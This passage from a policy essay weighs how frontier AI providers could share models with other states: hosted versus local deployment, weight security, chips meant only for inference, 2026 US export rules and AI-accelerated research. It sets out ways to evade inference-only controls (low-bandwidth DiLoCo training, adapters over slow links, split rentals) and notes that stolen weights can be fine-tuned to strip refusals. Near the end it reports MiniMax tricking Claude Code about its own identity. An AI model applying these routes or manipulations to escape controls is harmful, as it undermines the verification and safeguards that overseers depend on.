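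For a closed frontier model, only the provider can compare hosted and full fine-tuning directly, because nobody else has the weights. A government instead chooses between light changes to a very capable hosted model and unlimited changes to a weaker one it can download. For drafting letters or applying tax rules, the hosted model could easily be better despite the restrictions. A government that wants good results in a neglected language should test both on the same local tasks before it insists on holding the weights.

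### Moving the machines into the country

A provider can also run its model in a data centre inside the recipient's country. This keeps data in the country, but the provider still operates the service and can switch it off. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke access at any time. This makes stored data unreadable to Microsoft, but an ordinary model needs readable text to answer a question. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their European services in court. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that by making such promises, the companies implicitly concede that their services remain exposed to US jurisdiction.

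A local company can operate the data centre instead. In France, S3NS, which is majority-owned by the defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French companies, runs Microsoft's. This makes it harder for American authorities to demand data, but both companies still depend on an American supplier. OpenAI planned a similar arrangement for German public employees in 2026, using Delos Cloud, which belongs to the software company SAP and runs on Microsoft's Azure.

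An air-gapped installation has no connection to outside networks. The provider therefore can't see queries or detect misuse, distillation or theft. It also can't switch the model off remotely, although it can stop supplying updates. Local staff with security clearance usually administer the machines, and if they can read the weights, the arrangement is effectively local custody.

Encrypting the weights is meant to prevent this. The provider delivers the encrypted weights to a machine with an enclave, a protected area of the processor whose contents are encrypted so that even the machine's administrators can't read them. When the machine starts, the processor produces a signed report of the software it is running, a process called remote attestation. The provider releases the decryption key only if the report matches an approved version. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected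 API documentation* describes using such techniques to protect both weights and prompts on Google-managed hardware at a customer's site. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), customers also get audit logs and detailed access controls.

Google offers this platform in connected and air-gapped forms, but an air gap weakens the provider's control over an enclave. The provider can withhold a decryption key only if the machine has to request it. An air-gapped machine can't contact the provider, so the means of decryption must be on site, where the owner can attack the hardware indefinitely.

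| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can see the queries | Who can switch it off | Who can alter the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval through an API | Provider | Customer and provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Provider | Customer and provider | Provider | Provider, using the customer's examples or grader |
| Provider-run local data centre | Provider | Customer and usually provider | Provider, or the host state by force | Provider |
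| Air-gapped installation | Local administrators, unless the weights are encrypted | Customer | Customer | Whoever can read the weights; provider through updates |
| Connected enclave | Provider, if the seal holds | Customer, if the approved software sends nothing out | Provider, by refusing a key; customer | Provider |
| Local custody | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

### Which motives remain

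The next table assumes that the provider succeeds in keeping its weights unreadable in every hosted arrangement.

| Motive | Retrieval through an API | Hosted fine-tuning | Provider-run local data centre | Air-gapped installation | Connected enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity of service | No | No | No | Mostly, but without guaranteed updates | No |
| Protection from foreign law | No | No | Partly, more with a local operator | Mostly | Mostly, for the content of queries |
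| Classified use | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Partly |
| Local language and law | Law, but little for language | Mostly | Depends on the tuning offered | Depends on the tuning offered | Depends on the tuning offered |
| Inspection of the model | No | No | No | No | No |
| Domestic skills | Using models | Using and adapting them | Using them | Using and running them | Using them |

No hosted option lets the recipient inspect the weights or learn to build a model like the one it uses. None provides full continuity either, because even an air-gapped system goes out of date. OpenAI sells national partnerships (Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 by June 2026) that let countries adapt its models but not examine or modify the underlying systems. Commercial decisions can also end these arrangements. OpenAI, for example, shelved its planned British data centre project on its own initiative.

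A leader could meet some of these needs without moving the weights. For example, it could let a government's experts study the model in a supervised room on the provider's premises. The experts would have to trust that the model in the room was the same one answering their citizens, but remote attestation could help verify that.

Local engineers can also learn on models that are already public. *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) describes Soofi S, a German language model released in 2026 with its weights, training data and methods, which companies can run on their own hardware. Its developers trained it on up to 1,024 graphics processors in Munich, which also gave a German team experience of a substantial training run. A government could keep such a model in reserve in case a foreign provider withdrew its service. The model would be weaker than the foreign service, but essential offices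 could stay open and the threat of withdrawal would matter less.

### Mistral's two arrangements with the French state

The French government uses models from Mistral AI, a Paris company, under two degrees of local control. In March 2025 Mistral signed a protocol with AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's AI agency. The ministry said the protocol would cover joint research, including on robotics and models that run directly on equipment, and finished products for the forces.

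According to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, a three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025. The agreement lets the forces and affiliated bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission, use Mistral's models, software and services under AMIAD's supervision. Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* reports that Mistral will deploy its products on France's own infrastructure and that the work includes fine-tuning models. Army Recognition expects the forces to use them mainly to summarise reports, translate manuals and search maintenance records.

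The agreement thus puts the machines, the queries and the supervision under French control. Running a model on the ministry's own machines normally means storing the weights there too. Mistral still controls new versions, and the ministry's position after three years will depend on its licence. The model will keep answering unless a technical lock stops it, but without updates it will gradually fall behind newer models.

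Some dependence on the United States remains even here. The ministry commissioned the Mont-Valérien supercomputer from Orange, a French company, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American one. The US government could delay replacement parts or the next machine, but it could not read the queries or remotely shut down the computer, which has no outside connection.

For ordinary office work, the French civil service chose to try a hosted service whose supplier and operator were both subject to French law. Under the Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), the state's digital directorate agreed to test Mistral's proprietary models until June 2026 on dedicated infrastructure run with the cloud company Outscale. The infrastructure meets SecNumCloud, France's strictest standard for cloud security. The ministry contributed at most €129,849 and was to receive a chat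 assistant based on Mistral's commercial Medium model. The trial was meant to show what officials needed before the state decided what to buy.

That makes the French case much easier than an AI bargain. A French court could settle a dispute, and the government has little reason to fear that a French company would cut off the French army. An American developer that installed a frontier model at Mont-Valérien would be relying on a foreign military not to copy it, and France would probably not accept a remote off switch in a system its forces depended on.

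### What a leader loses if the weights escape

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A connection that carries a billion bits per second could transmit it in a little over two hours. In its own data centre, a provider can slow theft over the network by capping the data that leaves the building, though a cap doesn't stop someone who can physically remove the disk. At 10 million bits per second, transmitting the model would take more than nine days, during which someone might notice.

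The provider may never learn of the theft, because copying leaves the original file intact, as SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024. Even if it does, it can only cancel an account and stop selling answers. It can't find and delete every copy of the file. Anyone with a copy can also train away the model's safeguards. Removing refusals should be even easier than restoring knowledge that the developers filtered out, because a model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge.

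Stolen weights are also a much better starting point than stolen answers. The holder skips pre-training, can see the model's full reasoning, and can have it score a student model's own attempts without the risk of losing accounts. The holder can also continue training the stolen model directly, so its researchers start from the frontier as of the day of the theft.

The damage to the leader's advantage fades as better models appear, but a fixed danger, such as help with making a pathogen, lasts until defences improve or the same ability becomes available elsewhere.

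The risk of theft also grows with the number of sites. If each site had a 2 percent chance per year of having the weights stolen, and the risks were independent, ten sites would have about a 45 percent chance of at least one theft in three years (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45). A well-informed attacker would choose the weakest site, so adding one poorly protected partner could increase the danger far more than the average risk per site suggests.

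### RAND's security levels and foreign sites

In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for weights. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
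| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of a report that the company's chief executive co-wrote, the report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack. A system has to withstand every method a given attacker could use, so excellent encryption doesn't compensate for careless hiring.

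SL5 is still a goal for the developers themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and sets a target of reaching the level by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because operators have to plan these years ahead. If purpose-built facilities need that long, a partner country's existing data centre is unlikely to reach SL5 sooner. Countries with experience of protecting military secrets may eventually reach the higher levels, but many of the poorer states that a bargain is supposed to help would struggle to find enough security-cleared staff.

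A high security level would not protect the weights from the host government either. The state controls the building, can order its citizens to cooperate and can take as long as it needs to open a machine. Mont-Valérien has no internet connection and a cleared French staff, which should make it hard for Russian or Chinese hackers to reach a model there but would also make it hard for an American provider to check what the French were doing with it.

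Any foreign engineers who installed the model could leak know-how as well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that valuable methods aren't contained in a single file that someone can lock away, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Joint research of the kind France arranged with Mistral would be even riskier for a provider that wanted to keep its methods secret.

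A provider could station its own guards at a foreign site, but the host's police could remove them. It could instead design machines that erase their keys when someone tampers with the hardware, as a supplier might seal a uranium centrifuge. If the seal worked, the weights would stay secret, but the host would lose its service during the dispute, when it most wanted continuity. A false alarm could also shut down a hospital system.

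## Supplying compute for inference but not for training

A leader that keeps its model weights at home can still supply chips. The recipient could use them to run openly available models, keep its citizens' data in the country and depend less on a foreign provider from day to day. But the same chips can train new models, so several proposals try to supply computing power that works only for inference. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted depends on telling inference from training, and its inspectors would first check whether a data centre's chips are running an existing model or training a new one.

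### Memory, speed and rhythm

Training needs much more memory than inference. To run a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, the chips must hold 2 terabytes (TB) of weights, plus a working record of each conversation. To train it, they must also hold a proposed change for every weight and running averages of earlier changes, which determine how far each weight moves. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 TB in total. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so inference needs at least 25 H100s and training at least 200.

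Inference can need even less memory, because developers often compress the weights to one byte each. Thirteen H100s could then hold the model. The 16-chip cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could therefore run a model of this size, but would have little memory left for conversations.

Inference and training also strain different parts of the chip. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips read weights from memory again for each token, so they spend much of their time waiting for data. Training processes whole documents at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busier. A chip with fast memory and modest arithmetic can be good for inference but poor value for training.

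Training also has a more regular pattern of activity than public inference. The chips repeat the same step for weeks, computing and then exchanging results, and their power use and network traffic rise and fall together. Public inference varies with customer demand, which is high in office hours and low at night. Someone with a power meter could often tell a large training run from a chatbot. It would be harder to tell the training run from a batch job in which a model processes ten million stored documents and keeps every chip busy for days.

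### What the links have to carry

Training and inference differ most in how much the chips must communicate. In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different text. After every step, each group sends out a proposed change for every weight and gets back the combined version, which keeps the copies identical. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, that is 2 TB in each direction, or about 4 TB per step for each group.

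During inference, each group can serve its own customers without communicating with the others. Only prompts and answers have to travel, and each token takes up a few bytes.

| Speed of one link | Synchronising one training step (4 TB) | Sending a million tokens (about 4 MB) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) | 80 seconds | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 10 Gb/s | 53 minutes | About three thousandths of a second |
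| 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) | About a year | 32 seconds |

Real clusters split this traffic across many links. If 1,000 chips share a copy of the model and each has its own 400 Gb/s link, each link carries a thousandth of the data and the exchange takes 0.08 seconds. With 10 Gb/s links, it would take about three seconds, which a developer could probably tolerate. A limit on each link therefore achieves little unless it also limits the total bandwidth out of each group of chips.

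### Slowing the links between groups

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes limiting communication between chips by grouping them into pods, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside. Special network equipment would have a physical switch with two speed settings, for example 1 Mb/s and 400 Gb/s, and an inspector could see which one was in use. Operators could add this equipment to chips they already own. The inspector would need access to the building but not to the algorithms, weights or data, which makes this one of the less intrusive ways to check on a rival.

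Large training runs usually use thousands of chips, so the proposal suggests that pods of around a hundred might be small enough to prevent them. Much smaller pods would also prevent large models from running at all.

A pod of a hundred chips can still do substantial training on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach their limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed per chip, a hundred would reach it in about four months, and a data centre with 50 pods could train 50 separate models at once. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less compute. Keeping the pods separate prevents the recipient from using the whole data centre for one frontier run, but inspectors would have to look inside the pods to detect smaller runs.

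The limit also has to be severe. From October 2022, American export rules barred sales to China of chips that combined high performance with very fast links. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose direct links to neighbouring chips ran at less than half the speed of the H100's. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers could work around that reduction, but the switch's slow setting is 400,000 times slower than its fast one.

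### Building the limit into the chip

A manufacturer could instead sell chips that are bad at training because they have slow links, little memory and only low-precision arithmetic. These limits make training slower and more expensive, but a state with enough of the chips might train anyway, and the chips would report nothing to an inspector. Low precision is a particularly weak barrier, since DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers.

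A chip with one model's weights built permanently into its circuits couldn't train a new model. It couldn't run newer models either, so the recipient would have to keep buying new chips. If the model were secret, the recipient could try to read its weights from the circuits with a microscope.

Under another proposal, each chip would exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips, whose cryptographic identities it would check. A buyer could not then combine several small shipments into one large training cluster, and smuggled chips would be worth less. But the restriction has to be designed into the chip, so it would not affect chips already sold. The owner could also try to route data through the ordinary computers that the chips are plugged into, so the manufacturer would have to slow that path as well.

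Scher and colleagues want chips to eventually have tamper-resistant controls, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections. They would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. They point out that if nobody knows where a chip is, its owner can decline to install the new firmware.

A state that openly breaches the agreement can expel the inspectors, flip the network switches itself and have a training cluster soon afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place shortens the warning time, whereas a country that had to rebuild its AI infrastructure from nothing might need a decade or more. A leader that rents out chips on its own territory avoids this danger, but the recipient then has to accept a service that the leader can switch off.

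### What a cloud operator can see

A cloud operator can tell, without reading a customer's files, how many chips the customer rents, how long it keeps them, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. If thousands of chips exchange terabytes at regular intervals for a month, the customer is almost certainly training a model. Dennis and colleagues suggested that cloud providers use this kind of classification to look for high-risk training.

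A customer who wants to hide a training run can divide the work among several operators, so that each sees only an ordinary-sized job. The customer can also generate dummy traffic or vary the load, though this wastes some computing. Operators will also mistake some other work for training, because a large weather simulation, for example, also keeps many chips busy and in constant communication.

The method also depends on an operator that wants to detect training. If the recipient's own ministry runs the national data centre, the leader would need its own monitors there or instruments that the ministry couldn't alter.

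Checking customers' identities is simpler, but it shows who is renting the chips, not what the chips are used for. Even who is behind a rental can be hard to establish. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre of the Malaysian company YTL. A check that stopped at Speedmatrix would have missed Alibaba.

### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

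Telling training from inference gets much harder when a model learns from its own attempts. Generating the attempts is inference, and according to Interconnects it accounts for most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. An operator that classified a cluster by what it did most of the time could therefore label such a training run as inference.

Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's main reinforcement learning phase generated about 2 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes roughly two operations for each weight the model uses, and training on it takes about six. R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, so generating the tokens took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, and training once on all of them would have taken about 4.4 × 10²³. By this count, generation is a quarter of the operations, but it takes a larger share of the chips' time because they often sit idle during generation while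 data loads from memory.

Whether generation counts as training or inference could decide whether a run is legal. Scher and colleagues would ban further training of existing models above 10²³ operations, and R1's run would exceed that on either figure. But if inspectors counted generation as inference, and the developer trained only on the most useful eighth of the attempts, the training would come to about 5.5 × 10²² operations, well under the limit. A treaty has to count generating the attempts as part of the training run, so inspectors must know what the recipient does with its model's answers.

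Reinforcement learning can also be split between pods. Most of them can generate attempts and send back the text, while one pod does the training. The others need updated weights from time to time. Sending all 2 TB of weights would take 27 minutes over a 10 Gb/s link and about six months at 1 Mb/s, so the 1 Mb/s limit seems slow enough to prevent this kind of training.

Low-rank adapters change that conclusion. They suit reinforcement learning well, and one with 0.4 percent as many weights as the trillion-weight model would take up 8 gigabytes and cross a 1 Mb/s link in 18 hours. The recipient could therefore send every pod a new adapter each day, over a link that the inspectors had chosen in order to prevent training. The model would probably learn less from attempts by a day-old version of itself than from fresh ones, but this method of training would still work.

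Ordinary inference can also produce training data for another model, and this does not take much compute. In about two weeks, sixteen chips could have generated the examples used to distill DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models.

### More inference as a substitute for training

Running a model for longer can make up for some of the training it lacks, but the gain varies a great deal. Repeated attempts helped GPT-4o only a little in competition mathematics. They help more where success is obvious, as when a hacker makes many attempts on a network and needs only one to work.

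In an AI bargain, then, a generous supply of inference can increase the danger even if the recipient never trains a model. Scher and colleagues list the shift towards heavier use of inference, which began with OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, among the developments that could weaken their plan. They also worry that a new method that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning could arrive with little warning. Controls on inference would have to be more intrusive than controls on training, because inspectors would need to know what people were asking the model to do.

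### Training that rarely synchronises

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method weakens link limits in a different way. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, often hundreds, before the groups combine their accumulated changes. If they do this every 500 steps and each step takes ten seconds, they need to exchange data every 83 minutes. Sending 4 TB over a 10 Gb/s link takes 53 minutes, so a single connection that would be far too slow for ordinary training is fast enough for DiLoCo.

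The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the developer may get a worse model or need more compute to train an equally good one. The 1 Mb/s limit would also still slow training for a model this large, because one exchange would take a year, or about three months if the developer compressed each number from 16 bits to four.

The recipient's staff could bypass the network by carrying data between pods on portable drives. This would be impractical in ordinary training, where pods exchange data after every step. But if the pods could train for several hours between exchanges, a few trips a day would be enough. An inspector who relied on slow network links to prevent training would therefore also have to monitor what people carry between pods.

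Memory is a second obstacle, because in the simplest form of DiLoCo each pod has to hold everything needed to train a full copy of the model. A trillion-weight model needs 16 TB by the common recipe, and a hundred H100s have 8 TB. But a hundred of Nvidia's newer B300s have almost 29 TB. A treaty that defined pods by the number of chips would become weaker with each new generation of chips, so it should limit each pod's total memory and processing power instead.

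### The American rules of 2026

The US government both loosened and tightened its controls on computing power during 2026. The controls depend mainly on who uses the chips and how many they use. In January the government began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where previously it had presumed it would refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) contains the conditions. (The bureau is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.)

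Chips qualify only if their processing performance and memory speed stay below set limits. Memory speed matters especially for inference. There is no limit on the speed of links between chips, although such a limit would do the most to keep the chips out of large training runs. An independent laboratory only has to confirm that the links are no faster than the exporter declared.

The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. The exporter must give the bureau a list of intended remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The receiving facility must also "manage and limit" rented computing, "including AI model training and inference", to keep out unauthorised users. The rule therefore applies the same checks to training and inference.

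One condition applies only to weights produced by training. A company that rents out the chips must ensure that neither it nor its customers transfer weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it had trained on rented H200s. The condition would be hard to enforce, because the bureau would first need to establish which chips had produced the model, and nobody can recall weights once the public has downloaded them.

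In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself is located. The requirement dated from November 2023, but after the government stopped enforcing a later rule that had absorbed it, exporters were unsure whether it still applied. Legitimate data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

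Under the guidance, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent access to them from a Malaysian company. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the bureau had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud.

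The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to such companies. If a data centre takes on these customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Data centres that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips for American-owned companies there are exempt if whoever exports or transfers them meets reporting requirements.

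The rule does not separate training from inference. Its stated aim is to make it harder for the companies to train advanced models, but it restricts computing power usable for "training or running" them. Whether the restriction applies depends on where the customer is headquartered and the amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, either in one data centre or across several that work as a unified whole.

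An H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 of them. That many chips could run about 30 copies of the trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the chips would need about seven weeks to perform as many operations as DeepSeek used to train V3, though real training runs often achieve lower speeds. The rule therefore allows substantial training as well as inference below the threshold.

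A customer might also rent just under the limit from each of several unrelated operators. The rule counts data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data, including through digital links. But an operator might not be able to tell that a customer had joined its cluster to others with a method like DiLoCo, which needs little traffic between clusters.

The first reports suggest that the rule matters to Chinese developers. The Business Times' sources feared that it would cause further delays at Z.AI and Moonshot, although Moonshot's estimate assumes that it loses all its overseas computing. Asian data centres have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, a modest drop that could have other causes.

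The rule makes an exception for only one type of work, commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. The bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. But companies train and run recommenders on the same kinds of chips as language models, so a data centre that relies on the exception will need a way to tell what its customer is doing. An AI bargain that allowed only inference would need to solve the same problem for every customer above its threshold.

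## Frontier access as a help to the recipient's own AI research

Chips are of little use without engineers who know what to run on them, and a frontier model can do part of those engineers' work. It can write the code that trains a model, plan an experiment and run variations overnight, work out why a cluster keeps crashing, build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and search the literature for methods worth trying.

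Unlike distillation, using a frontier model to help with AI research does not require training on its answers. If the frontier model fixes a training script, the recipient's model still learns from the recipient's own data, but sooner. An inspector who searched that data for the frontier model's answers, or tested the finished model for a watermark, would find nothing. Filters that block dangerous answers would not stop this help either, because a working training script contains nothing about pathogens or exploits.

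Some uses of a frontier model fall between training on its text and using it as a research aid. Anthropic reported that, for reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria. None of Claude's text has to enter the training data, but its grades still shape the model being trained.

MiniMax says an agent running on its own M2.7 model covers 30 to 50 percent of its reinforcement learning team's workflow, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. The agent does literature research, tracks experiments, finds bugs, analyses results and corrects code, and researchers step in for critical decisions.

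### From faster tasks to faster progress

Suppose a model assists with a share p of the work and makes that share s times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so a project that used to take one year now takes (1 − p) + p/s years:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half the work in a one-year project goes ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 years, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even an infinitely fast assistant could not raise the speed-up above 2, because the other half of the work would still take six months.

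The formula counts only people's time. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and faster programming doesn't give them more of it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for research. If compute stays the same, a labour speed-up of 1.8 makes progress only 1.8^0.55, or about 1.4, times as fast.

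| Share of work assisted | Speed-up on that share | Labour speed-up | Speed-up of progress with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 50% | 5× | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 50% | 10× | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| 80% | 10× | 3.6× | 2.0× |
| 95% | 20× | 10.3× | 3.6× |

The exponents are assumptions. If extra thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, scarce compute reduces the gain further. If every chip is already in use, new ideas have to wait to be tested.

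The share of the work a model can do matters more than how fast it does it. If the model does half the work, doubling its speed from five times to ten adds about 9 percent to the overall labour speed-up. Raising the share from 50 to 80 percent at the tenfold speed nearly doubles the speed-up. A better model therefore helps mainly by taking on work that a weaker one can't do.

Measured speed-ups can also overstate how much AI helps research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, separated gains in speed from gains in value in a May survey of AI use. People with AI tools take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing before. These tasks can show a large speed-up while adding little to the research.

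### What researchers have measured

METR's first randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), had 16 experienced developers work on software projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools dated from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to distrust self-reported gains.

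METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time and the new recruits took 4 percent less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR considers these figures very weak evidence and probably too low, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

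Faster coding can also create work elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites data on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual gains persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than the gains. In the formula, more reviewing lengthens the unassisted part, which cancels some of the speed-up.

These studies cover ordinary software, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers AI research itself. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic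 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and other analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

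If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that a model's capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the methods. Training compute did not grow faster than before, so efficiency would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much labour, or perhaps ten times because the easier ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

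Under the formula, a model must assist with more than 90 percent of the work to speed up labour tenfold, however fast it is. That requirement is hard to meet, given METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

Staff estimates are weak evidence that frontier access helps a recipient's own AI research. Anthropic's employees had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, thought the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

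Tadepalli offers an explanation in which AI contributes less to the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips for experiments. Those chips become more valuable when researchers have more ideas to test. If experimental compute grew in step with the researchers' productivity, AI would account for about 44 percent of the acceleration and the extra compute for 36 percent. Researchers would then need to be only two to three times as productive to produce the efficiency gain Cotra describes. Tadepalli concedes that AI's share would be larger if extra compute became steeply more expensive.

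### Recipients with fewer chips and less experience

METR's result comes from a company with many chips and highly skilled staff. In Greenblatt's model, if AI speeds up researchers equally at a small laboratory and a large one, and neither gets more chips, progress at both speeds up by the same factor. But the leader can usually get more chips. If researchers at both become four times as productive and only the leader quadruples its experiment compute, the leader's progress becomes four times as fast and the recipient's becomes 2.1 times as fast.

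The recipient also starts from behind. With equally good staff but a tenth of the leader's compute, it would progress at about 35 percent of the leader's pace. To match that pace, its researchers would have to become 6.6 times as productive while the leader's researchers became no more productive. Epoch AI notes that laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, and warns that companies with more compute can also run more copies of the best models on their own research.

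The leader's researchers may also have better AI assistance than its customers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than they sell and estimates that they use something like 10,000 times as much compute to run their AIs as outsiders do. A customer also lacks the company's experience of using AI for research. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's assessment removed information that could accelerate other developers. By Bot Mutiny's account, this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

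Weaker staff could gain either more or less than strong ones. An engineer who has never run a large cluster may save days when a model identifies a common fault. By contrast, the developers in METR's first trial already knew their projects very well, which may be why AI slowed them down. But an inexperienced team is less likely to notice that a promising result comes from a faulty test, and may use scarce compute following it up.

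A recipient that is behind can work on problems that others have already solved. Epoch AI mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. An AI assistant that can read the papers and run the tests should shorten such work. Research help could therefore let a recipient reach a given level of dangerous capability sooner, even while the leader pulls further ahead.

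The effect of a leader withholding access depends on which other models the recipient can use for its research. The Decoder reports that M2.7 won medals at an average rate of 66.6 percent in 22 machine learning competitions, compared with 75.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On tasks like these, a company with M2.7 would have lost little by giving up Claude. It would lose far more if the frontier model could do work that its own model can't, such as planning a long series of experiments.

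### Bans on building competing models

Providers' terms already prohibit much of this use. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which covers research help as well as training on outputs. OpenAI's services agreement is narrower and, with some exceptions, forbids using outputs "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". Code is an output, so a customer who trained a rival model with a script that GPT wrote would probably break this rule too.

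Such clauses protect a company from competitors, whereas an AI bargain needs to keep the recipient from building dangerous models. A national model for a neglected language might compete with Claude without being dangerous, and a model built only for military hacking might not compete with any commercial product. The parties would have to agree on which kinds of model the recipient may build with the provider's help.

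They would also have to detect violations. The joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued in September 2026 mentions that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for internal software development. The work included generating, analysing and refining code, and the agencies list it separately from MiniMax's distillation. They do not say whether the software was for training models or for MiniMax's consumer apps. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

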